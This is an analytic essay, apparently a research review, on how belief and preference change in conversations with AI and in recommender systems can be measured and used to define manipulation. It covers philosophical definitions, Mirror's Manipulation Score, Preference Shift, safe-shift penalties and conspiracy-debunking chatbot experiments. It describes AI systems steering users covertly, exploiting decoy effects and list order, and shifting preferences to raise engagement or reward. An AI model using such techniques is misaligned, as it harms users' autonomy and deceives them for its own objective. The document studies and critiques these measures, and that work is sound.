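# Measuring belief change in conversations with AI, and whether it can define manipulation

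## Beliefs, attitudes, preferences and definitions of manipulation

To study how conversations with AI change people's minds, researchers usually ask people to rate a statement before and after they talk to a chatbot. The difference between the two ratings is easy to compute, but it is less clear whether it can help define manipulation, which most writers use only for improper ways of changing someone's mind. Definitions of manipulation tend to depend on how a change came about, or on the state the person would or should have been in without it.

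Suppose a woman reads the statement "A congestion charge would be good for this city" and sets a slider at 40, on a scale from 0 (disagree completely) to 100 (agree completely). She talks to a chatbot for ten minutes and then sets the slider at 55. Most people would call this persuasion if the chatbot gave her accurate traffic figures from cities that have such a charge, and something worse if it made the figures up, but her rating is 55 in both cases. To call the change manipulation, an observer would have to know how the chatbot influenced her, whether her rating would have changed anyway, and whether 55 is in some sense worse for her than 40. They would first have to know what kind of mental state the slider recorded.

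### What the slider records

A belief is how strongly a person takes a statement to be true, and a credence is a belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An attitude is how strongly a person favours or opposes something. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate their agreement or support. A preference is a ranking of options that should explain what the person chooses.

Her 40 can be read in all four ways. As a belief, it means that she leans towards thinking the statement untrue. As a credence, it is a 0.40 probability that the charge would leave the city better off, which later rises past even odds to 0.55. As an attitude, it is mild opposition that has turned into mild support. As a preference, it means that she favoured the city without the charge, and the conversation has reversed that. Her beliefs and preferences can change separately. She may have learned that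 the charge would cut traffic more than she had supposed, or she may have learned nothing about its effects and begun to care more about quiet streets. Because "good for this city" mixes a forecast with a value judgment, a single slider cannot show which of these happened.

Preference fits the slider rating worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison, "A prefers X to Y", unlike a judgement of fact or an evaluation of one item alone. A rating of the congestion charge does not reveal whether she would choose it over, say, cheaper buses. The points are also a problem. The economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists could not accurately measure amounts of pleasure and should therefore use only the order in which people rank things. On that view, the size of a 15-point move is meaningless, and the move matters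 only if two options change places. Later theorists found ways to put numbers on strength of preference, but they derive the numbers from a person's rankings, whereas with a slider the person gives the number directly.

She may also have had no preference at the start. According to the same encyclopedia entry, people's rankings are often incomplete, and in different ways. If reflection would have led her to only one ranking, a conversation that gets her there has uncovered a preference she already had. If several rankings were open to her, the conversation has helped to form her preference, and she gave the 40 only because the question required a number.

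### Bounded rationality and the idea of a state

People have limited memory, time and attention, so their decisions depart from ideal reasoning in predictable ways, a pattern known as bounded rationality. The decoy effect is a standard example. A shopper is choosing between a cheap phone with little storage and an expensive phone with a lot. The seller adds a third phone at the expensive phone's price, with more storage than the cheap one but less than the expensive one. Hardly anyone buys the third phone, since the expensive one is better for the same money, but its presence makes the expensive phone look like good value, and more shoppers choose it. An ideal reasoner would not change her ranking of the first two phones because of a third she was never going to buy. Because the effect is predictable, the seller can use it to steer shoppers toward the expensive phone.

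One family of definitions builds on this. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, describes manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, often covertly. But some use of people's biases is hard to avoid. Defenders of nudges, which are small, non-coercive changes in how a choice is presented, point out that a cafeteria manager must put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the counterexample of a man in a packed subway car who cannot avoid bumping into people, and who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing doors. He is not excused just because some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, a chatbot has to put some argument first, but this alone does not make every choice of order innocent. According to the entry, there is no consensus on which psychological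 mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

A formal definition of exploitation also needs something for the influence to act on. Modellers call this a state variable, a quantity that summarises the information about a person at one moment that a modeller needs to predict what comes next. For a ball in flight, position and velocity together are enough to predict the path without knowing the ball's earlier history, leaving wind and spin aside. Height alone is not enough, because a ball two metres up may be rising or falling.

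Two people may both rate congestion charges at 40 on a slider, though one has never thought about them and the other has read about them for years. If the same conversation moves the first person to 55 and leaves the second at 40, their initial ratings alone were not enough to predict its effect. The model would also need to include, perhaps, how firmly each person held their view and which arguments they had already heard.

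### Definitions of manipulation

Philosophers have offered three main accounts of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject collects counterexamples to each. In the first, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. A strict reading of this covers little beyond subliminal advertising as people imagine it, and misses the ordinary guilt trip, while a looser one wrongly includes graphic warnings about smoking and even dressing up for an interview. The second account treats manipulation as tricking someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, unwarranted guilt, or too much attention to something that matters little, but nagging and emotional blackmail need not involve a trick. The third treats manipulation as pressure, which explains nagging well but leaves out trickery.

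Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, joined the three accounts with an "or". On their definition, a language agent (an AI system that acts only by producing text) manipulates a person if the person registers something from it and responds in a way that benefits the agent, and if that response results from any one of three causes:

- the person's rational deliberation has been bypassed;
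- the person has adopted a faulty mental state;
- the person is under pressure, because the agent imposes a cost for not doing what it says.

A response "benefits" the agent, in the technical sense used here, if it improves the agent's score on the objective that its developers trained it to pursue. This condition separates manipulation that training rewards from plain error. The definition does not require intent. Kenton and colleagues concede that it may be too broad, since it can cover a moving story or a joke that works by briefly creating a false belief. They accept this because, for safety, they would rather know about such behaviour even where it does the person good.

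*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary, but does not settle on one definition. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. It has intent, in the paper's sense, if it behaves as if it were planning towards an objective, which makes no claim about consciousness. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm, on one proposal the paper discusses, means that the person would have been better off on balance if the system had not acted.

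Some of these conditions call for a reading of the person's mind, and others for an examination of the system.

| Condition | Proposed or discussed by | What an investigator would examine | Does it need a measured mental state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the system | Kenton and colleagues | The training objective, and whether the person's response improved the score | No |
| Bypassed deliberation | Kenton and colleagues | How the person arrived at the new view | Yes, though a process and not a level |
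| Faulty mental state | Kenton and colleagues | The person's state, and a standard it falls short of | Yes |
| Pressure | Kenton and colleagues | The costs that the system imposed, and whether the person gave way to them | Not a belief about the topic |
| Incentives | Carroll and colleagues | The training set-up | No |
| Intent | Carroll and colleagues | Whether the system adapts so as to keep its influence | No |
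| Covertness | Carroll and colleagues | What the person knew about the influence | Yes, but awareness, not opinion |
| Harm | Carroll and colleagues | The outcome, and what would have happened otherwise | Only where the harm lies in beliefs, preferences or feelings |

The slider bears most directly on whether a person's mental state is faulty, but what counts as a fault depends on whether the slider records a belief, a credence or an attitude. A belief is faulty if it is false, whereas a credence of 0.55 is faulty if it fits the evidence badly. It is unclear what would make mild support for a congestion charge faulty, unless that support rests on a false belief about what the charge does. Theorists also disagree about whether the trickery account requires the state to be faulty in fact or in the influencer's own eyes. A campaigner who sincerely passes on a bad argument manipulates on the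 first version but not on the second.

The two papers differ on whether manipulation must be covert. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite, because a person who is aware of the influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Yet many people would call a teenager who nags for a new phone manipulative, even though the teenager hides nothing. If the chatbot openly pesters the woman until she moves the slider to 55 to make it stop, Kenton and colleagues' pressure clause can cover the case, but a definition that requires covertness excludes it. She may also have moved the slider without changing her mind at all. Covertness is also awkward to measure, because participants can be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it influenced them may itself prompt a yes.

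Judging whether a shift is harmful requires a benchmark to compare it against. The simplest is the person's initial state, so that any large departure from it counts against the system. Carroll and colleagues reject this because people change without being manipulated and many changes are good, as when a news service keeps its readers informed. Some formal models of recommender systems instead estimate the "natural shift" that would have happened without the system. But a natural shift may itself lead towards polarisation, and somebody has to decide what "without the system" means.

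The cruder rule is still in use. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) mentions unfair and non-transparent means in its definition, but then uses a significant opinion shift as the indicator of "successful persuasion and manipulation". By that rule, a 15-point shift might be enough to classify the chatbot that quoted accurate traffic figures as manipulative.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the target's mental state no role in defining manipulation. He argues that a definition made of alternative criteria keeps the false positives of each, and that manipulation cannot be identified from the text alone, since "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an honest complaint. On his account, an influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the choice of means is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to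 the person. A chatbot that picks its arguments only because they shift people's slider ratings would therefore be manipulating someone even if that person's rating never changed. This definition avoids having to determine the target's mental state but requires establishing why a system produced the words it did.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, distinguish manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments and leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs. They report that researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence in practice. Other evaluations identify manipulation by the process used. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, looks for the subversion of honesty, transparency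 and autonomy.

### The basic experiment

Most experiments measure persuasion but don't settle whether it is legitimate, which requires a separate argument. Participants first rate a statement. Researchers then randomly assign them either to a conversation in which a chatbot argues for a position or to a control group, which may talk to a chatbot about something unrelated or have no conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again. Bengio and colleagues report that these ratings are generally self-reported agreement and that some studies use a fixed text instead of a conversation.

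Two quantities come out of this design, and they are easy to confuse. The belief shift belongs to one person:

belief shift = later rating − baseline rating = 55 − 40 = 15 points.

The persuasive effect belongs to the comparison between groups:

persuasive effect = average later rating after persuasion − average later rating in the control group.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the persuasion group ends at 52 and the control group at 45. The average belief shift in the persuasion group is 12 points, but subtracting the control group's shift of 5 leaves a persuasive effect of 7. Those 5 points would have come without the chatbot's arguments, perhaps because people thought the question over after being asked it. Random assignment justifies the subtraction because it makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation.

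The subtraction works only for groups, because nobody can observe what the woman would have answered had she not talked to the chatbot. It might have been 47, 55 or 60. An average effect of 7 points could mean that everyone moved up by 7, or that half the participants moved up by 27 and the other half moved down by 13. So a persuasive effect does not show how much of her 15-point change the chatbot caused.

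Measuring belief change also does not separate the change people wanted from the change they did not. Someone may ask a chatbot for the best case against her own view in order to test that view. Carroll and colleagues describe the choice of baseline as a puzzle for experimental design because users cause some of the change themselves, and it would be wrong to hold the system responsible for that part. For recommender systems, they suggest asking users how they would like to be influenced, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. Asking the same questions in chatbot experiments seems sensible too, though a person whom a chatbot has misled may approve of the change for the reasons it gave her.

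The control group provides one benchmark, an estimate of where the persuaded group would on average have ended up without the conversation. Researchers need another source for where the group should have ended up, which is sometimes easy to find. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,242 participants on trivia questions, in which conversations with AI systems changed beliefs about the correct answer by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for conversations with other people. Trivia questions have known correct answers, so a researcher can tell whether a belief moved towards the truth or away from it. The congestion charge has no such answer, because experts may dispute the forecasts and residents differ in their values.

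## How recommender models define manipulation by a change of preference

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, products or news stories to show a person. Designers usually judge it by how often people click on what it shows. Clicks can rise because the system has learned what people want or because it has learned to exploit their bounded rationality, and the number of clicks can't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, some researchers record a user's preferences before the recommendations begin and compare them with what the user does afterwards.

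Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, built a simulation framework of this kind, called Mirror. They assume that a user's behavior at any moment reflects her true preferences at that moment. They define manipulation as a change in her preferences that happens while she uses the system and raises the platform's revenue, for instance through more clicks. This definition leaves out intent, covertness and harm. If a music app introduces someone to jazz and she then plays more songs, the app has manipulated her by this definition. Kenton and colleagues also require a benefit to the system, but they require an improper cause as well, whereas Zhu and colleagues require only a change in preferences alongside the benefit.

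### How Mirror works

Mirror has no human participants. An "action model", M, stands in for each user. It takes the user's current features u, a document d (anything a system can recommend) and the full list D that contains d, and returns the probability that the user clicks on d. The action model can be a handwritten rule or a neural network trained on records of real clicks.

The journal version, *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), divides the procedure into four stages:

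1. Each simulated user scores every document alone. The score is M(u⁰, d, {d}), the chance of a click when d is the only item on the list and the user has not yet seen any recommendations. These scores are the user's initial preferences.
2. Simple strategies make recommendations to the users, which produces training data. In most of the experiments, one strategy follows the initial preferences and another pursues clicks, and the researchers mix their data in different proportions.
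3. The researchers train a recommendation algorithm on the data and let it interact with the same users.
4. They compare the resulting clicks with the initial preferences.

Scoring documents one at a time removes two kinds of influence. There are no neighbouring items to make a document look better or worse, and the user has no history with the system that could have changed her taste. Other influences remain, such as a flattering photograph or a misleading title. Zhu and colleagues accept this and study only manipulation through the order of items on a list and the order in which items appear over time.

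### Clicks, favourites and the Manipulation Score

The click-through rate (CTR) of a list is the average click probability of its N documents:

CTR = [M(u, d₁, D) + … + M(u, d_N, D)] / N

Mirror then marks the K documents with the highest one-item scores as the user's favourites. The favourite click-through ratio (FCTR) is the share of expected clicks that go to them:

FCTR = (sum of click probabilities of the favourites on the list) / (sum of all click probabilities on the list)

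Suppose a list has three documents with click probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and only the second is a favourite. The click-through rate is 1.8 / 3 = 0.6, and the favourite ratio is 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5.

The Manipulation Score compares a list D with a reference, marked U, made from the same documents in an "unbiased" order:

Manipulation Score = exp( max{(FCTR_U − FCTR_D) / (FCTR_U + FCTR_D), 0} + max{(CTR_D − CTR_U) / (CTR_U + CTR_D), 0} )

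One term grows when a smaller share of clicks goes to favourites with the list than with the reference, and the other grows when the list gets more clicks overall. If neither happens, both terms are zero and the score is exp(0) = 1, which means no manipulation. The score's upper limit is e², about 7.4.

### A decoy among trains and coaches

The paper's first version, *Understanding or Manipulation* (2022), includes a worked example of a user choosing how to travel based on time and price. We can call the main options a train (time 0.1, price 0.8) and a coach (time 0.8, price 0.2). The decoy is a second coach (time 1.0, price 0.4) that is slower and more expensive than the first.

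When the user sees a single option, its utility U is minus the sum of its time and price, and the chance of a click is exp(U) / (exp(−1) + exp(U)). This gives 0.525 for the train, 0.50 for the coach and 0.40 for the worse coach, so the user slightly prefers the train to the coach.

When she sees several options, she follows a different rule and tries to avoid regret. The regret R of an option is the sum, over every other option she has seen, of how much slower and how much more expensive it is. Its advantages do not count. The probability of choosing option i is

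exp(−Rᵢ) / (exp(−1) + sum of exp(−Rⱼ) over all options seen),

where exp(−1) stands for choosing nothing.

When she sees only the train and the coach, the train's regret is 0.6, because it costs 0.6 more, and the coach's is 0.7, because it takes 0.7 longer. She chooses the train with probability 0.39 and the coach with probability 0.35. When the worse coach is added, the first coach's regret stays at 0.7, because it is both faster and cheaper than the worse one. The train's regret rises to 1.0, because it costs 0.4 more than the worse coach. She now chooses the train with probability 0.24 and the first coach with probability 0.33, so the first coach has become the more likely choice of the two although neither has changed.

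A recommender can strengthen this effect by changing the order of the list. The simulated user always looks at the top item, looks at the middle one with probability 0.8, and at the bottom one with probability 0.6, so she is more likely to compare the two coaches if they fill the top two places. The 2022 version has figures for two orders of this list, and for two orders of a list in which an intermediate option (time 0.45, price 0.5) replaces the decoy.

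| List | Click probabilities, top to bottom | CTR | FCTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy present, train at the top | 0.38, 0.24, 0.14 | 0.2559 | 0.4992 |
| Decoy present, both coaches above the train | 0.39, 0.21, 0.19 | 0.2642 | 0.2415 |
| No decoy, train at the top | 0.36, 0.28, 0.15 | 0.2663 | 0.4508 |
| No decoy, train at the bottom | 0.34, 0.29, 0.17 | 0.2663 | 0.2140 |

Moving the two coaches to the top raises clicks by about 3 per cent and halves the favourite's share of those clicks. If the list with the train at the top is the reference, the favourites term is 0.2577 / 0.7407 = 0.348 and the clicks term is 0.0083 / 0.5201 = 0.016. The Manipulation Score is then exp(0.348 + 0.016), or about 1.44.

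Almost all of that comes from the favourites term, and the lists without a decoy suggest that position accounts for most of it. When the train moves from the top to the bottom of those lists, clicks don't change, but the favourite ratio falls from 0.4508 to 0.2140. With the train-first list as the reference, this gives a score of 1.43. By this measure, a list with no decoy and no extra clicks is nearly as manipulative as the list built to exploit the decoy effect. The result also conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' starting definition, which requires a gain for the platform. Their formula adds the two terms, so a list can score well above 1 on the favourites term alone.

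The favourite ratio also treats a narrow preference like a strong one. The user would click on the train 52.5 per cent of the time if it were shown alone, and on the coach 50 per cent of the time. If the list steers her from the train to the coach, she loses little by her own initial standard, but the ratio counts every click that moves to the coach fully against the list.

### Which order is unbiased?

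These scores depend on the reference list, and more than one list fits the printed definition. An order counts as unbiased if, for a user in her initial state, the click probabilities never rise from one place on the list to the next. Both the list with the train at the top (0.38, 0.24, 0.14) and the list that exploits the decoy (0.39, 0.21, 0.19) meet this condition. The formula uses the lowest favourite ratio and the highest click-through rate among all unbiased orders, so any unbiased order scores 1. Read literally, the definition therefore gives the decoy list a score of 1 instead of 1.44.

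The revised text of December 2023, which carries the journal's reference number, keeps the same inequality. Elsewhere, Zhu and colleagues describe an unbiased strategy as one that ranks items by their one-item scores. They probably intend this definition, which would leave the train-first list as the only reference. But in the transport experiment, their unbiased strategy shows the two lists without a decoy equally often, although the one-item scores favour the train over the coach there too.

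Any definition based on clicks within the list has this difficulty. People tend to look at the top of a list first, so click probabilities often fall from top to bottom whatever the order. The definition then accepts orders in which items already benefit from their position or from a decoy. The reference has to come from outside the list being tested, and in Mirror only the one-item scores can provide it.

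### Users modelled on real clicks

Zhu and colleagues also ran a version with 35,000 search queries. The simulated user was a neural network that some of them had previously helped develop to imitate the clicks in real search logs. They compared DeepFM, an algorithm that scores each document separately, with SetRank, which considers the whole list. When both were trained on an equal mix of preference-following and click-seeking data, SetRank drew slightly more clicks than DeepFM (0.2031 against 0.2010), and a smaller share of them went to favourites (0.7293 against 0.7467). SetRank's Manipulation Score was 1.138, against 1.122 for DeepFM. A strategy that could consult the user model and pick the order with the most clicks scored 1.384.

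A third algorithm, LambdaFM, had fewer clicks than SetRank and an even lower favourite ratio. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that some departures from users' preferences are not effective manipulation. But LambdaFM is the most manipulative of the three by their own score, at 1.154. The list without a decoy has the same problem.

The training data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. As the share of click-seeking data grew, all three algorithms drew more clicks, but fewer of those clicks went to users' favourite documents. When Zhu and colleagues trained SetRank only on click-seeking data, the user's favourite and least favourite documents both had an average position of about 3 out of 5, so her initial preferences no longer affected where they appeared. An algorithm can learn this behaviour from an earlier system's records without any designer intending it.

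Zhu and colleagues conclude that real users can be heavily manipulated, but their evidence comes from a network that imitates them. In this network, each click depends only on the user, the document and the documents above it, so a document's one-item score equals the chance that the user clicks it when it is ranked first. Some people click the top search result because they trust the search engine to put the best result first. If the network has learned that habit, its "initial preferences" already include an effect of ranking.

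### Preference Shift

The Manipulation Score applies to a single list. In the transport example, the user's one-item scores are the same after she has seen the decoy as before, so her taste has not changed in any lasting way. For changes over many rounds, Zhu and colleagues define Preference Shift. They ask the simulated user to score the documents alone again after round r, rank her favourites, and compare that ranking Lᵣ with the initial ranking L₀:

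Preference Shift = 1 − RBO(L₀, Lᵣ, p)

RBO is rank-biased overlap, a measure of how similar two rankings are. At each depth k, it takes the share of items that the two rankings have in common among their first k places, and it gives more weight to the top:

RBO = (1 − p) × sum over k = 1, 2, 3, … of p^(k−1) × (number of shared items in the first k places) / k

The researcher picks p between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top few places in the ranking. A Preference Shift of 0 means the ranking did not change, and 1 means the two rankings have nothing in common.

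Suppose two long rankings are identical except that the top two items have changed places, so A, B, C, D becomes B, A, C, D. At depth 1 the rankings share nothing. From depth 2 onwards they contain the same items, and the overlap is complete. Treating the rankings as endless,

RBO = (1 − p) × (0 + p + p² + p³ + …) = (1 − p) × p / (1 − p) = p,

and the Preference Shift is 1 − p. With p = 0.9 the swap counts as a shift of 0.1, and with p = 0.5 it counts as 0.5. Swapping the items in second and third place instead gives p(1 − p)/2, which is 0.045 or 0.125 for the same two values. So a shift of 0.1 means little unless the researcher also reports p.

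Preference Shift uses only rank order, so it does not depend on how strongly the user feels. Two nearly tied items can swap places after a tiny change in score, while Preference Shift stays at 0 if the user loses much of their interest in the top item but still ranks it first. Anyone who shares Pareto's view that only order can be measured would count this as an advantage.

Zhu and colleagues tested the measure in a simulation with ten topics, where each user starts with a limited amount of time. They compared a strategy that planned ahead with one that followed users' preferences. The planning strategy drew fewer clicks for the first nine rounds but more from the tenth round on, when many users of the preference-following strategy had run out of time. Over 20 rounds, the planning strategy produced a Preference Shift of 0.0203, compared with 0.0024 for the preference-following one. It succeeded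 by moving users towards topics with better documents, which used up less of their time. By the paper's definition this is manipulation, though it also resembles what a good teacher or librarian does.

A shift may also have little to do with the strategy being tested. In an experiment with a user model trained on data from NetEase's games, a system designed not to manipulate anyone, which always followed the initial preferences, still produced a Preference Shift of 0.6495. A system trained to maximise clicks produced 0.7736, so most of its shift would have arisen under the preference-following system too. Zhu and colleagues subtract the preference-following system's value when they plot these results, which leaves about 0.12. How to interpret that difference depends on whether the preference-following system is the right comparison.

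A system can also influence its users by keeping their preferences from changing, which can make them more predictable and more profitable. This would produce a low Preference Shift, so a low value does not rule out influence. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examines whether Amazon's book recommender has made it harder over time for users to change their preferences. The study used a real commercial system instead of simulated users, but had access to only a biased fraction of the data that the recommender used.

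### Safe shifts and the delicate state

Systems that maximise engagement over a long period may do better by changing their users' preferences. A devoted fan of one topic may click more reliably than someone with mild, mixed interests, so a system that turns casual users into devoted fans gets more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". They study recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

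Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, set out to detect such changes before a company releases a recommender. In their model, a user's preferences at time t are a vector uₜ, and the value she gets from an item x is the product uₜ · x. Her preferences are part of a larger internal state, which contains everything needed to predict her long-term behaviour. In their simulations, this state also includes her beliefs about what the system will show her next, so two users with the same preferences can develop differently because they expect different recommendations.

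Carroll and colleagues do not try to say which changes are good. They choose a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be especially harmful, and flag a recommender if its effects differ much from these. The difference is

D = sum over time of the average of (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ^safe),

where xₜ is the item the user chose and uₜ^safe is what her preferences would have been under the safe shift. If she values an evening's videos at 8 by her present preferences and would have valued them at 3 by the safe ones, that evening adds 5 to the difference.

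The simplest safe shift is no shift, which keeps a user's initial preferences as the standard. Carroll and colleagues call this very crude, since it would reward a system for keeping people the same. The alternative is a "natural preference shift", which is how the user's preferences would have changed without the system. Ideally, this would be how preferences change in a person who could see all available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. No such person exists, so Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that picks items at random. This removes the system's ability to steer users, but a random feed still influences them.

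The test used simulated users whose choices became more predictable when they held certain preferences, so a system could gain by shifting users toward those preferences. The table shows engagement under three sets of preferences for systems whose training and evaluation could use the simulated users' true preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
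|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises long-term engagement, with both safe-shift measures added to its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system looks best if its users' current preferences are the only standard. The choices it led them to make had negative value when judged by their initial preferences, or by those they would have developed with a random feed. Adding the safe-shift measures to the training objective, as in the third system, removed most of this problem. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, though it was about 30 per cent. The third system's good results on the two safe-shift measures are not surprising, because it was trained on them. It is more informative that this system still came out ahead when the researchers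 trained it on a learned model of the users instead of the users themselves.

Another approach is to remove the recommender's incentive to change preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if a system should not use it as a means to an end. A designer who treats a user's preferences as delicate trains the recommender only on the reward that does not come from changing them. The system is still rewarded for finding a film she will like, but not for changing her tastes to suit the films it has. The designer does not have to decide which preferences would be better for her, but does have to specify which part of her is delicate and model how recommendations affect it and how it affects the reward.

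A system can change someone without having an incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues found that a recommender that optimized only immediate engagement, and so had no reason to prepare users for later rounds, still drew them towards the same region as the long-term recommender, though less strongly. The delicate state criterion concerns the system's incentive and the safe shift criterion concerns the change in the person, so a system can meet either one without meeting the other.

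### Five requirements for a usable state

The formulas in these papers work only if the mental state used to define manipulation has certain properties. We can infer five from the formulas, though none of the papers sets out general conditions for such a state.

1. **The state exists before the interaction.** Mirror needs a set of favourites before the user sees any recommendations, and Carroll and colleagues use her initial preferences as one of their standards. If she has no view until the system prompts her to form one, there is nothing for it to have changed.

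2. **A researcher can read the state without changing it.** Mirror's users can score a hundred documents and begin the experiment exactly as they were, because the researcher can run the scoring without updating their features. Carroll and colleagues avoid asking users anything and infer preferences from past choices, but for this they must assume a rule that connects preferences with choices.

3. **The state predicts choice.** A departure from initial preferences is meaningful only if people usually follow them. The researcher also has to measure the state separately from the choice it is supposed to predict. If every click reveals the user's true preference at that moment, as Zhu and colleagues assume, then she truly preferred the coach once the decoy appeared, and nothing in her behaviour could count as a mistake.

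4. **The state is comparable over time.** Preference Shift compares rankings of the same documents by the same user, scored in the same way. If she came to understand a document differently, a change in its score would not necessarily be a change in taste. And if her preferences themselves change, her earlier and later selves may judge the same outcome differently, a problem that models with changing reward functions take up directly.

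5. **The state comes with a benchmark.** Mirror uses an unbiased order, and Carroll and colleagues use initial preferences or a random feed. For beliefs there is a further candidate, the conclusion that an ideal reasoner would draw from the same evidence. Without a benchmark, a shift shows only that something changed.

The transport example meets the first two requirements because its designers wrote the user that way. The regret rule gives every option the same score when it appears alone, since there is nothing to compare it to and so no regret. Zhu and colleagues therefore added the separate rule based on time plus price. The train is the user's "real" favourite because they decided that the rule for single options would define her preferences and the rule for several options would describe her errors. A real traveller might insist that she knows what she wants only after comparing the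 options, in which case the score for an option on its own would not be her true preference.

### From recommendations to conversations

The parts of these models have rough counterparts in an experiment with a chatbot.

| In the recommender models | In a conversation experiment | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|
| One-item score | Baseline rating | The score is a chance of acting, while the rating is a number that the person reports |
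| Preference Shift | Later rating minus baseline rating | Preference Shift compares whole rankings, while the difference in ratings concerns one statement |
| Manipulation Score | Action against the baseline, with a benefit to the system | The researcher must observe an action and decide whether it fits the rating |
| Unbiased order or random feed | Control group | The control group shows an average, not how this person would have changed |

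If the woman whose rating of the congestion charge rose from 40 to 55 had also rated cheaper buses at 60 both times, her ranking of the two policies would not have changed. A measure like Preference Shift would then be 0, while the change in her rating would be 15 points. Both results would be correct, because the first measures whether the order of her options changed and the second measures how far her rating moved.

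Suppose she then signs a petition for the charge, and the chatbot's developer is paid for signatures. A conversational version of the Manipulation Score would count her signature as an act against her baseline rating of 40, and the payment as the platform's gain. It would do so even if the chatbot had shown her accurate traffic figures and she had changed her mind for good reasons, because Mirror fixes the user's favourites before the interaction begins. Comparing the signature with her later rating of 55 avoids this problem, but then a chatbot that had deceived her into that rating would seem to have helped her act on her own view. The score needs a benchmark that allows for legitimate learning, and neither of her ratings provides one.

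In Mirror, researchers can compare the score with the click because both come from the same function, but they cannot tell from a person's rating of 40 how likely she is to sign anything. They also cannot show her the charge "alone", the way Mirror shows a single document, because the wording of the question, that week's news and the earlier questions are all part of the setting in which she answers. Answering may also start her thinking about a policy she had never considered, and the researchers cannot reset her and repeat the conversation without that question.

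Zhu and colleagues can read their users' preferences because they have the function that generates those preferences. Carroll and colleagues used simulated users partly for this reason. They note that there is no ground truth for human preferences, and that their model's assumption that people have fixed preferences at any moment may be wrong. They suggest checking such a model by how well it predicts behaviour. But two models can predict the same clicks from different preferences, and under these papers' definitions, whether a person was manipulated depends on which preferences she had.

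## Conspiracy beliefs rated before, after and two months later

Researchers can look up a simulated user's preferences, but they have to ask real people what they believe. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans how strongly they believed a conspiracy theory before and after they discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model. Several later experiments reuse their procedure. Psychologists had long thought such beliefs unusually resistant to evidence. Most conspiracy theories are false, so researchers can usually compare the ratings with a right answer, as they can with trivia questions.

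### The 2024 experiments

The procedure has five steps:

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory she believes in her own words, along with the evidence that convinces her.
2. A language model condenses her description into one sentence.
3. She rates the sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). This is her baseline.
4. She has a three-round conversation with the AI, which has read her reasons and her rating and has instructions to talk her out of the theory. People in the control group have a similar conversation about an unrelated topic.
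5. She rates the same sentence again straight away. In the first of the two experiments, she also rates it 10 days and two months later.

Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversation took about eight minutes. In Study 1, 1,055 people completed the first ratings, and Costello and colleagues analysed the 72 per cent who described a conspiracy theory and believed it. Belief fell by 16.8 points more among those who discussed their theory than in the control group. In Study 2, which began with 2,286 people, the effect was 12.3 points. Most people did not abandon their theory, but 27 per cent of those who discussed it in Study 1 ended with a belief rating below 50, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

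Ratings did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and either follow-up. About 14 per cent of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if they had all returned to their baseline ratings, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. This persistence makes it less likely that people lowered their ratings only to be polite to the chatbot or the researchers.

These figures come from the original manuscript, which has since needed correction. *Science* warned readers in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added faulty rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added a corrected version to that dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). It has 748 people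 in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2, and its summary still gives a reduction of about 20 per cent that lasted two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

### Why belief fell

The drop in belief might come from the AI's arguments, from trust in a machine that seems neutral, or from having a friendly conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these possible causes one at a time in *Just the Facts*. In Study 1, each of 1,290 believers went through one of eight versions of the procedure.

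| Version | Average belief shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Original procedure | −10.9 |
| The AI has instructions to inform, not to persuade | −11.6 |
| The AI writes about half as much | −13.8 |
| Participants know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | −9.1 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | −11.9 |
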